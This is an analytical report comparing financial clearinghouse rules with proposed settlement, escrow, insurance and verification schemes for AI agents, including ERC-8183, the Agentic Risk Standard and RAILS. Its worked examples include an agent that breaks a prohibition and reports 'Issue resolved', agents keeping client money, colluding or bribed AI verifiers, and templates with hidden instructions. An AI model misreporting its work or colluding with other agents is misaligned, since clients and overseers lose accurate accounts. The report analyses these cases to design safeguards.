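The CFTC asked whether FTX could liquidate customers fairly without first asking them for money, whether enough buyers would be available around the clock, and whether forced sales could trigger more forced sales. It also questioned the size of the fund. FTX would prepare for the failure of its largest customer, or of up to three if the largest ones held less than 10% of all initial margin. A test based on a few large accounts suits a clearinghouse whose members are big banks. If thousands of small customers hold similar positions, the main danger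 is that many fail at once.

Markets Media's *Exchanges Oppose FTX Clearing Proposal Before Congress* reported that CME and ICE, which both run clearinghouses, opposed FTX's plan at a congressional hearing in May 2022. FIA, the trade association for futures brokers, raised concerns about the separation of customers' money, conflicts of interest and the size of the default resources. All of them stood to lose business to FTX. Other letters to the CFTC objected on grounds unrelated to competition. Small investors cannot watch their accounts while they sleep, and customers with the least spare margin would be sold out first. Those sales would push the market down, so more careful customers would be sold out later at worse prices.

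FTX collapsed that November and was found to have used customers' collateral for other purposes, which justified the concern about separating customers' money. LedgerX's customers, however, were safe. Its registration with the CFTC required it to keep their money separate, according to The Block's *CFTC targets influencer marketing, gambling-like trading in proposed prediction market rules* (2026).

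### US rules since FTX

That protection came from special conditions in LedgerX's own registration. The general rules did not cover the same problems, as CFTC commissioner Kristin Johnson pointed out (Hamilton, 2023). Clearing without brokers has since spread, largely through prediction markets such as Kalshi, where people bet on events. Better Markets (2026) warned the CFTC that under this model no broker guarantees customers' debts or checks who they are.

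On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed a rule that would let clearinghouses keep dealing directly with the public but require them to hold customers' money separately from their own. Direct customers could make only fully collateralised trades, according to UA.News' *US regulator proposes protections for prediction market clients*, which relays a CoinDesk report. If adopted in this form, the rule would prohibit FTX's combination of leverage and direct access. The public has 60 days to comment.

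The CFTC has been more open to leveraged trading through brokers and to trading at all hours. On 29 May 2026 it allowed Kalshi to list bitcoin perpetuals that trade day and night, and classed them as futures, not swaps. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Market That Never Sleeps* (2026) explains that margin must cover a one-day close-out for futures and a five-day close-out for most swaps. Under the square-root formula for initial margin, futures need about 45% as much margin as those swaps. CME sued in June, arguing that perpetuals are swaps.

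Weekend trading raises another problem, because banks are closed and members may be unable to meet a margin call. CME, which now trades crypto futures around the clock, generally requires members to deposit extra margin beforehand. In July the CFTC stopped CME's New York exchange from listing a crude oil future that would also have traded around the clock, saying it needed more information. It scheduled a discussion of continuous trading and clearing for 15 December, according to CoinGape's *CFTC Names Wall Street and Crypto Giants for Dec.15 Talks* (2026). In October it had also begun work on rules for leveraged crypto trading by the public, but National Law Review's *CFTC Proposes Federal Regulatory Framework for Leveraged Retail Crypto Trading* describes this as a preliminary step with no draft rules.

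### Speed against judgment

The faster an exchange acts, the less debt a trader can build up. Under the initial margin formula, the $50 million position with 2% volatility needs about $2.33 million in margin if closing it takes a day. It would need only about $43,000 if the exchange checked prices every 30 seconds and could sell at once. This smaller margin is why automated exchanges can offer high leverage to strangers.

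The formula assumes that prices move in small steps and that a buyer is always available. Automatic selling makes both conditions less likely to hold in a crash, because many accounts reach their minimum together and the software sells for all of them at once. Reverre objects that the software also sells each contract separately, so it may close offsetting positions in the same account at different times and prices. LCH could hedge Lehman's swaps before auctioning them because it held ample margin, which gave it time to find better prices.

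Time also allows people to notice mistakes. NSCC's staff can hold off a margin call if someone has entered a trade wrongly, while a forced sale at a false price is over before anyone can question it. The JELLY validators stepped in only after the vault had taken over the losing position, and by then any price they chose would have made one group of traders pay another. A short pause before large liquidations would let people check the price, but the loss could grow in the meantime, so the exchange would have to demand more margin. The CFTC's proposal for direct customers avoids this choice by requiring each account to hold the most it could lose. Nobody would then have to sell the account's positions in a hurry, but its owner would get no leverage.

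## Admitting agents and taking escrow or collateral

Before a clearinghouse guarantees anything, it decides who may join and takes their collateral. A settlement layer for AI agents would have to do the same, but it is less clear who its members would be. When an agent buys something, the member could be the wallet that pays, the agent that controls the wallet, the operator that runs the agent, or the developer of the underlying model.

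### Who the member would be

A clearinghouse can take money from a member, shut it out after a default, and recognise it if it tries to rejoin. The table compares the four candidates on these three points.

| Candidate | Assets to lose | Can the settlement layer exclude it? | Can it return under a new name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | Only its current balance | Yes | Yes, almost for free |
| Agent | None in law | Yes | Yes, by registering again |
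| Operator | Varies widely | Yes, if it has proved its identity | Only with some effort, such as forming a new company |
| Model developer | Usually substantial | Only along with everyone who uses its models | Hardly |

A wallet is an account that anyone can create by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, as Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy*, so banning one has little effect on its owner. The trader in the JELLY episode had more than one wallet.

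The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 gives each registered agent a more formal identity, a public token to which clients can attach ratings. By 13 May 2026 people had registered more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a working service. On Ethereum the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents, and one transaction registered 182 of them. An owner who loses one agent to a ban may have hundreds more. Owners can also sell a token along with its ratings.

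Virtuals, a platform for launching agents on Base, links each agent's identity to its funds. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) reports that each agent is a token that is also its wallet, and counts over 17,000 launches by September 2025. But the operator still decides how much to leave in the wallet.

Xu nevertheless wants agents to be members in their own right, owning assets and making contracts without a human sponsor. He accepts that today's agents have no legal status and that nobody can sue them. Since a new agent has nothing to pledge, he proposes that it stake its reputation, which it would lose on default. This may deter the agent, but the client can't recover a $500 loss from a forfeited reputation. Ratings are also cheap to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* puts the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent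 on the other two blockchains.

A large model developer has the assets, but it usually doesn't choose the job, set the budget or know the job exists. Excluding it would also exclude thousands of operators who had done nothing wrong, like expelling the maker of Cedar's trading software. And an operator can run a freely downloadable model without a contract with the developer.

The remaining candidate for membership is the operator, who can sign the rules, post collateral and be sued. In Gong's account, the legal principal is always a person or institution, and the software only acts on its behalf. The settlement layer could treat all of an operator's agents and wallets as accounts under one membership and add up their exposures, so that the operator could not raise its spending limit by opening more wallets.

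This arrangement gives up open access. Gong notes that conventional finance would put a software agent through identity and money-laundering checks, account opening and an allocation of liability, whereas a blockchain requires only a wallet. Some projects check less than conventional finance does. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that on World Chain, a blockchain built around proving that users are human, a job can restrict the client and evaluator roles to verified humans. This makes it hard for one person to pose as many, but it doesn't show whether that person could pay for a loss.

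### Operators with little to lose

Suppose a firm called Juniper runs an agent that handles money for clients. On a $10,000 job, Juniper can spend $300 on extra checks that reduce the chance of losing the money from 6% to 1%. The checks save $500 on average, so a firm that had to repay every loss in full would buy them. But Juniper has only $2,000 to lose, so the checks save it 5% of that, or $100, and it skips them. Lawyers call a firm like this judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but cannot collect the full amount.

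Collateral of more than $6,000 would make the checks worth buying, since 5% of $6,000 is $300. Juniper doesn't have $6,000, so the requirement would keep it out of jobs of this size. Collateral therefore partly serves as an entry standard, without anyone having to inspect Juniper's accounts.

Reputation may restrain a firm like Juniper even without collateral, because clients avoid a provider with a bad record. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model the limits of this in *Tempting the Agent*. In their model an agent with a good and well-established reputation attracts more business. At any point it can keep working honestly, or take some of the money entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Reduced to its simplest form, cheating pays when

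x > L + c + s

Here x is the money the agent can take, L is the future profit it gives up by ruining its reputation, c is the cost of starting again, and s is any stake it forfeits.

Suppose an agent could take $10,000, its reputation is worth $6,000 in future profit, and starting over costs $500. Without a stake, cheating would leave its operator $3,500 better off, so the stake has to be at least $3,500. If the operator could rebuild the reputation within days, losing it would cost almost nothing, and the stake would have to be nearly $10,000. A better reputation doesn't necessarily reduce the stake needed, because it also brings larger jobs and so more money to take. Gatta and colleagues point out that a larger stake raises the cost of operating honestly, which can change how much effort an honest agent puts into its work.

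### Escrow for the fee

Escrow removes the need to trust the provider with the fee. Tiger Research illustrates this with a job on Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), through which agents hire each other. An agent that is setting up a lemonade shop asks for a poster and sets a budget of $50, and a design agent offers to make one in two days for $40. Under the draft Ethereum standard ERC-8183, by Crapis and colleagues, the job would run as follows:

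1. The client creates the job and names an evaluator and a deadline.
2. The two sides agree on $40, and the client pays it into a contract, here a program on the blockchain that holds the money.
3. The provider makes the poster and submits a reference to it.
4. The evaluator either accepts the work, and the contract pays the provider $40 less any platform fee, or rejects it, and the contract refunds the client.
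5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger the refund.

The client has no credit exposure on the fee, because the $40 is still in the contract if the provider disappears. Nobody owes a later payment, so the fee needs no margin. The provider has some protection too, because the client cannot withdraw the money once the job is funded.

The provider still depends entirely on the evaluator to be paid, however, because the draft has no procedure for disputes. A job can expire after the provider has submitted the work, and the draft lets the client act as evaluator. A client in that role could look at the poster, do nothing until the deadline and take the $40 back.

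The draft standard is closely related to ACP. Its mechanism is also called the Agentic Commerce Protocol, and two of its four authors use online handles that refer to Virtuals. The two differ mainly in scope. Virtuals handles a job's request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation on its own platform, while the draft specifies only the escrow and leaves bidding and entry checks to optional add-on programs called hooks. For example, a hook could check a client's identity before the client funds a job, or reject a provider with a poor reputation. Each client can therefore set its own entry standard, whereas a clearinghouse has to apply one published standard to everybody.

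ERC-8183 was still a draft in late November 2026. Its text requires the client to state the price it expects to pay, so that the provider cannot raise it at the last moment, but the sample funding function omits this check. If a client has authorised the contract to take more than the agreed sum, a provider could raise the price just before the payment goes through. *VCAP* (2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, relies on an outside payment system or custodian to hold the money.

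### What escrow leaves uncovered

Escrow protects only the client's fee. If the design agent never delivers and the next cheapest designer charges $60, the client gets the $40 fee back and has to pay another $20. A clearinghouse would have paid the extra $20 itself.

An agent can also cause losses far larger than its fee. A coding agent's error can take a company's service offline, and a tax-filing agent's error can lead to penalties and an audit. Refunding a $50 fee would cover only 1% of a $5,000 penalty.

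Some jobs, such as exchanging currency, create another exposure because the agent has to control the client's money before anyone can check its work. The draft standard's example of how a hook could handle this is not reassuring. Suppose a client hires an agent to swap $1,000 of one stablecoin for another and puts a $5 fee in escrow. The hook immediately passes the $1,000 to the agent. The agent must deposit the new coins before it can submit the job, and the client's chosen recipient gets them once the evaluator approves.

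If the agent keeps the $1,000 and submits nothing, the client gets back $5 when the job expires. If the agent deposits the new coins and the evaluator rejects the job, the hook returns those coins to the agent, which still has the client's $1,000. No step in the example recovers that money. A safer hook would hold the client's money until the new coins arrived and then exchange the two, but the agent would need $1,000 of its own to buy the coins.

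Longer jobs fit the standard even less well. In the online discussion of the draft by Crapis and colleagues, one participant pointed out that the standard assumes a single delivery, but the provider of an investment strategy opens a position and has to deal with it later.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for covering money in an agent's hands. Its Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) borrows from construction bonds, insurance, escrow and clearinghouses, and divides the money in a job into two tracks. The fee track uses escrow, much as in the poster example. The principal track covers money that the agent needs before it can start, for which a client can pay an underwriter, a firm that takes on a specified risk for a premium.

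The paper follows a user called Andy, who wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars by a deadline. His assistant agent offers a fee of $0.50, the agent that will do the exchange (the provider) asks for $2, and the two agree on $2. The job then proceeds like this:

1. Both sides sign one agreement that fixes the task, the fee, the deadline and the test of success. Every later step has to refer to it.
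2. Andy's assistant puts the $2 fee in escrow.
3. The provider asks for the $10 principal. The underwriter assesses the job, sets a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral from the provider.
4. Andy pays the premium, and the provider deposits the $1.
5. The assistant approves the release of the $10, and so must either Andy or the underwriter. The provider receives the money.
6. The provider makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
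7. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider gets the $2 fee and its $1 back. If it failed in a way that the policy covers, Andy gets his fee back and can claim his loss up to the policy's limit, and the provider may lose its collateral.

If the provider refuses to post collateral, or Andy declines to pay the premium, the job can go ahead only if Andy explicitly accepts the whole risk. Otherwise the job ends and the provider gets back any collateral it has posted.

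Suppose the provider keeps the $10, the policy covers the full amount and the provider forfeits its collateral. Andy recovers his $10 and his $2 fee and loses only the $0.20 premium. The underwriter pays $10, keeps the $1 collateral and the premium, and loses $8.80. It puts $9 at risk on each such job for $0.20, so it breaks even if about one job in 45 (2.2%) fails.

The underwriter does for Andy what a clearinghouse does for Alder, but without most of the safeguards that back a clearinghouse's promise. Andy has exchanged the risk that the provider fails for the risk that the underwriter does. ARS makes a reserve for paying claims optional. It also gives the underwriter no way to call for more collateral once a job is running. This limit hardly matters for a one-minute currency exchange, but it matters a good deal for leveraged trading, which Hua and colleagues include among the jobs for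 the principal track, because the loss can grow by the hour.

ARS also offers little protection when an agent that holds no client money causes harm greater than its fee. Hua and colleagues class tax filing as a job that needs only escrow because, they argue, the user can lose no more than the fee, but they warn elsewhere that a filing error can lead to penalties and legal disputes. They say extending ARS to non-monetary assets is straightforward but depends heavily on context, and they leave measuring many of the harms involved to later research.

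### Testing the standard in simulation

Hua and colleagues tested the principal track in a simulation of 5,000 separate jobs. The principal varied widely, with a median of about $55. The chance of failure varied by provider and averaged 15%, and every failure lost the whole principal.

The simulated underwriter used two formulas. M is the principal, p is the estimated chance of failure, and m and k are settings that fix where collateral starts to rise and how steeply:

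collateral = M ÷ (1 + e^(−k(p − m)))

premium = p × (M − collateral) × (1 + λ)

The premium is the underwriter's expected loss after collateral, plus a margin λ for costs and profit. With m at 0.20, k at 10 and λ at zero, a $100 job with a 15% chance of failure needs about $38 of collateral and a premium of $9.34. If the chance of failure is 30%, the collateral rises to $73 and the premium falls to $8.07, because the underwriter has less of its own money at risk.

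Users bought cover when they expected to lose more than the premium. The chance that a provider would agree to post collateral fell from 90% when the amount was negligible to 10% when it equalled the principal. If the provider refused, half the users went ahead without cover and the rest cancelled. The table gives the results for three kinds of underwriter.

| Underwriter | Jobs with cover chosen | Cut in users' average loss | Final balance |
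|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every risk, λ = 0 | 44.6% | 61% | −1,412 |
| Knows every risk, λ = 1 | 12.6% | 24% | positive |
| Misses every risk, λ = 0 | 82.0% | up to 91% | −67,483 |

Hua and colleagues conclude that an underwriter needs a positive λ to stay solvent. This is surely true of a real underwriter, which has staff to pay, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. An underwriter that knows every risk and charges exactly its expected loss (λ = 0) breaks even on average, so the loss of 1,412 could be bad luck in a single run. The balance was positive at λ = 0.1 and peaked at 9,431 at λ = 0.6.

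The worst underwriter produced the largest benefit to users. It rated every job as safe, charged nothing and took on huge losses. Users did well only because the simulation let it keep paying claims long after any real firm would have run out of money.

The figures for users' losses also exclude the premiums they paid. When λ is zero, those premiums roughly equal the underwriter's payouts, so users as a group gain mainly from the providers' collateral and from the cancellation of risky jobs. These cancellations also explain why failures fell by 12% to 23% in the tests that varied λ. A provider's chance of failing was the same regardless of its collateral, so the simulation cannot show whether collateral makes providers more careful, which was the reason for demanding it from Juniper.

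Some of the reported results are inconsistent. In the tests of underwriting errors, the paper gives about 19% as the highest reduction in failures but then reports reductions of 40% to 42% under other settings. The simulation assumed that failures were independent and that the evaluator always knew the true outcome. Hua and colleagues say they did not try to match real-world rates, and the simulation is best read as an illustration of how the parts interact.

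Three of the authors have a commercial interest in the idea. Two work for t54.ai, whose code repository hosts the standard. The third, Bryan Lim, is listed under Virtuals ACP and co-wrote ERC-8183. Virtuals already offers escrow for fees, so a standard that adds insurance on top would suit it. The other authors are at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia and Stanford.

### Full cover or partial cover

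The safest rule would make every provider post collateral equal to the most the client could lose, much as the CFTC has proposed for direct customers of clearinghouses. This may cost little for short jobs. If an operator can borrow at 8% a year, tying up $500 costs about 11 cents for a day and $3.30 for a month. But a firm like Juniper cannot borrow at 8%, and an operator with 200 such jobs open at once needs $100,000 in collateral. Many jobs also have no clear maximum loss on which to base the collateral, since nobody can say in advance what, for example, a coding agent's worst mistake would cost.

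Partial cover frees most of that money but brings back the problem of how much is enough, which margin exists to solve. Suppose each of the 200 jobs has a 2% chance of failing and losing its $500. On average four fail, and if the failures are independent, there is a 99% chance that no more than nine do. Collateral of $4,500 would then meet the standard that clearinghouses use, with less than a twentieth of the money that full cover requires.

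The jobs are unlikely to be independent, though, because one operator probably runs all 200 on the same model with the same instructions. A faulty update could make them all fail at once. The loss would then be $100,000, and clients or their underwriter would bear $95,500 of it unless a shared fund covered them.

The 2% failure rate is also a guess, because nobody has a long record of agents' failures to estimate it from. Hua and colleagues regard estimating such risks as the bottleneck for their standard, rather than the mechanics of settlement. If the true failure rate were 5%, the 200 jobs would lose $5,000 on average, more than the collateral meant to cover all but the worst 1% of cases.

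## Deciding that an agent has defaulted

When a clearinghouse member misses a margin payment, anyone with the bank records can see that the money did not arrive. But an agent can deliver on time and still fail, because its work may be poor, it may have broken a rule, or it may have done something its client never meant. Somebody has to judge whether it failed before a settlement layer can refund a fee or take collateral. Clearinghouses sometimes use judgment too, as LCH did when it declared Lehman in default before a missed payment. But LCH had to judge only whether Lehman could pay, which would soon have become clear at the next margin call.

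### From sorting a list to planning investments

Some jobs are much easier to check than others. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong et al., 2026), a survey of the systems through which agents trade, separates objective tasks, which a program can test against an agreed condition, from subjective ones, which need judgment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes a finer distinction. Programs can check software, legal work needs a qualified practitioner to check it, and a long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with.

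| Job | What can show that it failed |
|---|---|
| Sort a list of numbers | A short program, at once |
| Buy a 100-watt charger | The product's specification, from someone other than the agent |
| Fix a software bug | Automated tests, which can miss faults |
| Draft a supply contract | A lawyer's opinion, with which another lawyer may disagree |
| Plan ten years of investments | Nothing on the day of delivery |

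A client can check the sorted list without help, so it needs only an escrow that pays when the check succeeds. For the investment plan, a settlement layer could enforce only the terms it can check, such as the delivery date or a limit on risky assets.

An agent can also break the rules while finishing a job. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) scored agents on retail tasks, first by whether they finished and then by whether they also followed procedure. Under the second test, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 79% to 58%, and that of a Mistral model from 68% to 16%. Whether an agent has defaulted can therefore depend as much on the definition of default as on the agent's ability.

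### The RAILS procedure

The standard that Hua and colleagues propose for money in an agent's hands depends on an evaluator's verdict, but leaves open how the evaluator reaches it. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, a specification from June 2026, try to fill this gap. Both work for Evolutionairy AI, a Toronto company whose own reliability score for AI output would be one of the checks. A job under RAILS goes through these steps:

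1. The client and the provider sign a document that fixes the task, the prohibitions, the tests of success, the fee, the collateral and the deadlines. It also sets a floor, the weakest grade of evidence on which money may move.
2. The agent and outside systems collect evidence while the agent works, and each item gets a grade that depends on its source.
3. Several verifiers, which may be programs, AI models or people, examine the evidence. Each gives a verdict and lists the items it relied on.
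4. A program discards the vote of any verifier that relied on even one item below the floor. It combines the other votes into two verdicts, on whether the agent did the job and whether it kept to the rules, and adds a finding of fault and an estimate of the loss.
5. The settlement system moves the money provisionally. The decision becomes final once the evidence meets the floor, the verifiers' combined confidence reaches an agreed minimum, no serious disagreement remains and the time for appeals has run out.

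RAILS uses six grades of evidence:

| Grade | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent | "Issue resolved" |
| Signed self-report | The agent, with its digital signature | A signed code change |
| Witness | A third party who saw the work | A reviewer's signed approval |
| Receipt | An outside system with no interest in the result | A testing service's signed log |
| Attestation | Tamper-resistant hardware | A test log signed by that hardware |
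| Proof | Mathematics | A proof that a program ran correctly |

A signature shows who made a claim, but not that the claim is true. Witnesses and receipts both outrank signed self-reports, but neither outranks the other, and a rule that sets one as the minimum grade of evidence does not accept the other. A verifier that has a witness's account and then also checks a receipt loses its vote under either minimum, even though its evidence has improved.

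The provisional period also needs a payment system that can reverse a transfer. RAILS treats x402 as one such system, although x402 payments go straight to the seller. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan concede elsewhere that when a payment is instant and irreversible, RAILS can only detect the failure, assign fault and estimate the loss.

### A $1,500 software job

In the specification's main example, the company Acme hires a coding agent to fix a bug that charges customers twice when a payment notice arrives twice within five seconds. The fee is $1,500, and the provider posts $500 of collateral. The agent has 24 hours to finish, and either side then has 24 hours to appeal. The signed document forbids adding outside code without approval and requires at least attestation to release the fee.

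The agent fixes the bug, but uses an outside code library, and reports "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." Six verifiers examine the work. An AI judge accepts the report and passes the job, but its vote doesn't count because it lists the report among its evidence. Four of the other five also pass the job, including a human engineer who overlooks the new library. The fifth, a simple program that compares the list of libraries before and after the fix, fails it.

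RAILS concludes that the agent did the job but broke the rules. Removing the library would cost about $200, so Acme keeps $200 of the fee and the provider gets $1,300. The $500 stays on hold until the appeal period ends. RAILS adds one completed job and one violation to the agent's record, which it calls a passport.

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan present the discarded vote as the safeguard at work, but the program that compared the libraries would have found the violation anyway. Their standard way of combining votes is also a weighted majority. With equal weights, four passes against one failure would have cleared the agent. The outcome in the example requires a further rule, for instance that a single failed check of a written prohibition is decisive, and RAILS leaves such rules to whoever runs the system.

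### The wrong charger

In a second example, a user lets a shopping agent spend up to $60 at approved shops on a laptop charger. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a set of signed credentials, records this permission. The RAILS document adds that the charger must supply 100 watts. The agent buys a 65-watt model for $45, and the shop ships what the agent ordered.

The card network records a valid payment, and the user has no complaint against the shop. RAILS compares the delivered charger with the job. The credentials show that the agent was allowed to make the purchase, but the product's specification shows the wrong wattage. RAILS finds that the agent stayed within its permission but failed the job and was at fault. It then sends the card network a request to hold the payment or start a reversal.

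The finding is right, but reversal is a doubtful remedy because it would take $45 from a shop that did nothing wrong. The agent is at fault, so its operator should pay, but the example includes no collateral to pay from.

### Checking, delay and collateral

A clearinghouse responds to more risk mainly by demanding more margin. RAILS can also check the work more thoroughly and hold the money longer. Before a job starts, it calculates a score that rises with the agent's authority, the money at stake, the vagueness of the task, the difficulty of undoing the result, the agent's poor record and the sensitivity of the field. The score places the job in one of four bands:

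| Band | Checks | Settlement | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One automatic check | Instant | None |
| Moderate | Automatic checks and an AI judge | After a short appeal period | Small |
| Elevated | Several verifiers | After a delay in escrow | Moderate |
| Critical | Several verifiers and a human arbiter | After a long delay | Full |

The software job falls in the moderate band, with collateral equal to one third of the fee. If the risk changes during a job, RAILS can pause the agent until the provider posts more collateral. This resembles a clearinghouse's intraday margin call.

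Each deployment sets its own thresholds between the bands, and no record of past losses supports them. A requirement for "moderate" collateral cannot be tested against actual losses the way a clearinghouse's 99% margin can. The bands also raise all three requirements together. A firm with little capital, like Juniper, might prefer a longer delay to more collateral, but the standard bands do not allow this.

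### What RAILS guarantees

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan state their guarantee in one line:

Emit(S) ⟹ cls(B) ⪰ φ

Here S is an instruction that moves a significant sum, B is the evidence behind the decision, cls(B) is the grade of that evidence, and φ is the floor, the minimum grade the parties agreed on. If RAILS issues the instruction, the evidence has at least that grade. The proof is short because the program refuses to issue the instruction otherwise. The guarantee does not cover whether the verdict is correct or the collateral is sufficient, and it rests on three assumptions.

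The evidence must be graded correctly. A provider might forge a receipt or reuse a real one from another job. RAILS detects reuse by tying each signature to one job, but it can't detect forgery with a stolen signing key. Grading can also go wrong without any attack. The charger example treats the shop's shipping record as a receipt from a disinterested party, although the shop wants to keep the sale.

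The rule depends on verifiers reporting honestly what they relied on, but a verifier that admits reading the agent's report loses its vote, so it has a reason to lie. An AI verifier may also be unable to identify what influenced its decision. RAILS audits a sample of past decisions. In the specification's simulations, the median time to catch a colluding verifier was about 547 rounds of audits when auditors checked 2% of decisions and 46 rounds when they checked 40%. A simpler precaution would be never to show verifiers the agent's report.

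The parties must agree on the right floor. A provider could persuade a client to accept a lower one, or use a template with hidden instructions that lower it. Marketplaces can offer templates with fixed floors and have the parties sign the final document instead of the request that produced it, but neither precaution protects a client who signs without reading the document.

### Tests on invented cases

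de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan have released a working version of RAILS but tested it only on synthetic data. In the main test, nine AI models acted as judges on 180 invented cases. When the agent's word was the only evidence, the models approved anywhere from none to 96.7% of the defective jobs. Mistral Large approved 86.7%. The four models that approved none of the defective jobs refused at least half of the legitimate ones. With RAILS in place, none of the nine let a defective job through.

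The test's design guaranteed that result. In 30 pairs of cases, the good job and the bad one came with the same report, so no judge could have told them apart. RAILS avoided errors by refusing every job that relied on the agent's own claims. When the evidence included an attested log that listed the failing tests, all nine models caught every defect without RAILS.

In another group of cases, only an unsigned note revealed the defect. Claude Opus 4.8 read the notes and flagged all but one case, while RAILS declined to decide because the notes fell below the floor. When RAILS declines, it issues no instruction, and the escrow's own rules determine where the money goes. Under ERC-8183, the client would get a refund at the deadline, even if the work was good.

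Setting a high minimum standard of evidence for every job blocks all payments when the evidence is thin. In a simulation, lowering the standard for small jobs let 40.7% of payments through, while 99.9% of the money still needed an attestation or better. But the simulation spread job values evenly on a logarithmic scale from $1 to $100,000, so jobs under $100 made up 40% of the total by number and 0.1% by value. Any cutoff near $100 would therefore give almost the same figures, which depend more on the chosen job values than on the quality of the procedure.

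### When the job itself is wrong

If a user asks for a hotel room from 12 June, but the agent writes 12 July into the signed document and books July, every check passes because the booking matches the document. The provider collects its fee and gets its collateral back. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan place this failure outside their guarantee. The gap is serious because the same agent may both interpret the request and carry it out. The user can catch the error by reading the document before signing, but this takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

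The record may also contain too little evidence to judge whether the agent made a reasonable choice. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a booking in which the seller's page did not show whether the stay fitted the user's budget. The only record of the terms shown was the agent's own, which RAILS would treat as a self-report. Payment protocols add signatures to the transaction but not to the decision that led to it.

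### Paid evaluators

ERC-8183's escrow relies on a single evaluator to approve work. Sun and colleagues tested it on a private blockchain, using jobs that a program could check. In their constructed cases, the escrow paid for all 12 bad submissions, because the evaluator approved them, and for only eight of 16 good ones. Requiring a program to confirm the result stopped payment for bad submissions, but good ones still went unpaid. All 16 good submissions were paid for once providers could run the program themselves. The cases show what the contract allows, but they don't measure how often real evaluators misbehave.

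Evaluators may also have reasons to misbehave. Another survey with the same short title, *SoK* (2026), describes providers that bribe an evaluator, secretly run one, or create many evaluator accounts to improve their chances of selection. An evaluator with no money at stake risks only its future earnings. If it posts a bond, Sun and colleagues show that direct bribery does not pay when

b > g ÷ (t × q)

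Here b is each evaluator's bond, g the provider's gain from a false approval, t the number of approvals it needs, and q the chance that an evaluator loses its bond for a false vote. If a provider could gain $1,000, needs two approvals, and the chance of a penalty is 25%, each bond must exceed $2,000. For a contract draft or a poster, a false vote may be so hard to prove that the chance is only 5%, and each bond must then exceed $10,000. If only approvals could be penalized, evaluators would also have a reason to refuse good work.

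### AI judges

AI judges are cheap and fast, but their errors vary with the model and the task. They tend to favour longer answers and their own output, and the order of answers can affect their verdicts. Sun and colleagues had 14 models grade answers to 120 requests. Human raters had found 48 of the answers good enough. A small Qwen model approved 57 of the 72 poor answers and rejected four of the 48 good ones. A larger Qwen model approved 16 of the poor answers but rejected 25 of the good ones.

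Adding judges does not reliably help. When two models both had to approve an answer, they let through 17 poor ones. Adding a third model and deciding by majority vote raised that number to 34. Requiring all three to agree lowered it to 13, but the models also rejected more good answers. Judges also share errors when they rely on the same model or sources. If the errors of n judges have a correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above two.

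A judge can also flag a problem without affecting the verdict. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found in one batch of generated conversations. In another set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted possible faults in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation had failed never used those notes. The judge had no category for faults such as ignoring a confirmation, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice".

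Clear criteria make AI judges more reliable. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) found close agreement between humans and an AI judge that worked from written grading notes, although the study counted ambiguous cases as agreement. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found AI judges most reliable on detailed factual criteria. So a verdict's quality depends partly on how carefully the parties described the job.

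### Challengers and human arbiters

Some designs accept a result unless someone objects in time and stakes money on the objection. This saves the cost of judging every job, but someone must still have a reason to check the results. If checking a poster costs $5 and 2% of posters are bad, a challenger breaks even only if a successful objection earns $250, far more than the $40 fee. Challenges therefore suit large jobs better than small ones.

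*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) relies on the seller's own order system to establish whether the seller delivered and how much to refund. An arbiter to hear challenges is optional, and without one the seller effectively decides both questions itself.

Human arbiters can interpret vague instructions, but they cost more than many jobs are worth, and they sometimes disagree. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), human reviewers agreed with each other on 93.3% of 60 administrative tasks and agreed with an AI judge at the same rate. Agreement would probably be lower on a contract draft or a poster.

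### Chains of subcontracted agents

Fault is harder to assign when agents hire other agents. In an example from de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, a logistics agent is allowed to book freight up to a set price. It hires a broker's agent, which hires a carrier's agent, which reserves a port slot above the limit. Nobody can cancel the slot, and the port has done nothing wrong.

RAILS requires a separate signed document for each hire. If the broker's document included the price limit, the carrier broke that limit and is in default. If the broker left the limit out, the carrier kept its agreement and the broker is at fault. Either way, the logistics agent has failed its client. Its operator could pay the client and recover what it can from the broker, which could do the same with the carrier, much as a clearinghouse member is responsible for its clients' trades.

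Suppose the overspend is $3,000 and the carrier is at fault but can pay only $500. The broker owes the rest and can pay $1,000, so the logistics operator bears the remaining $1,500. This gives each operator a reason to hire subcontractors that can pay. If every subcontractor kept its agreement but the result still failed the client, the first operator bears the loss because it wrote the instructions.

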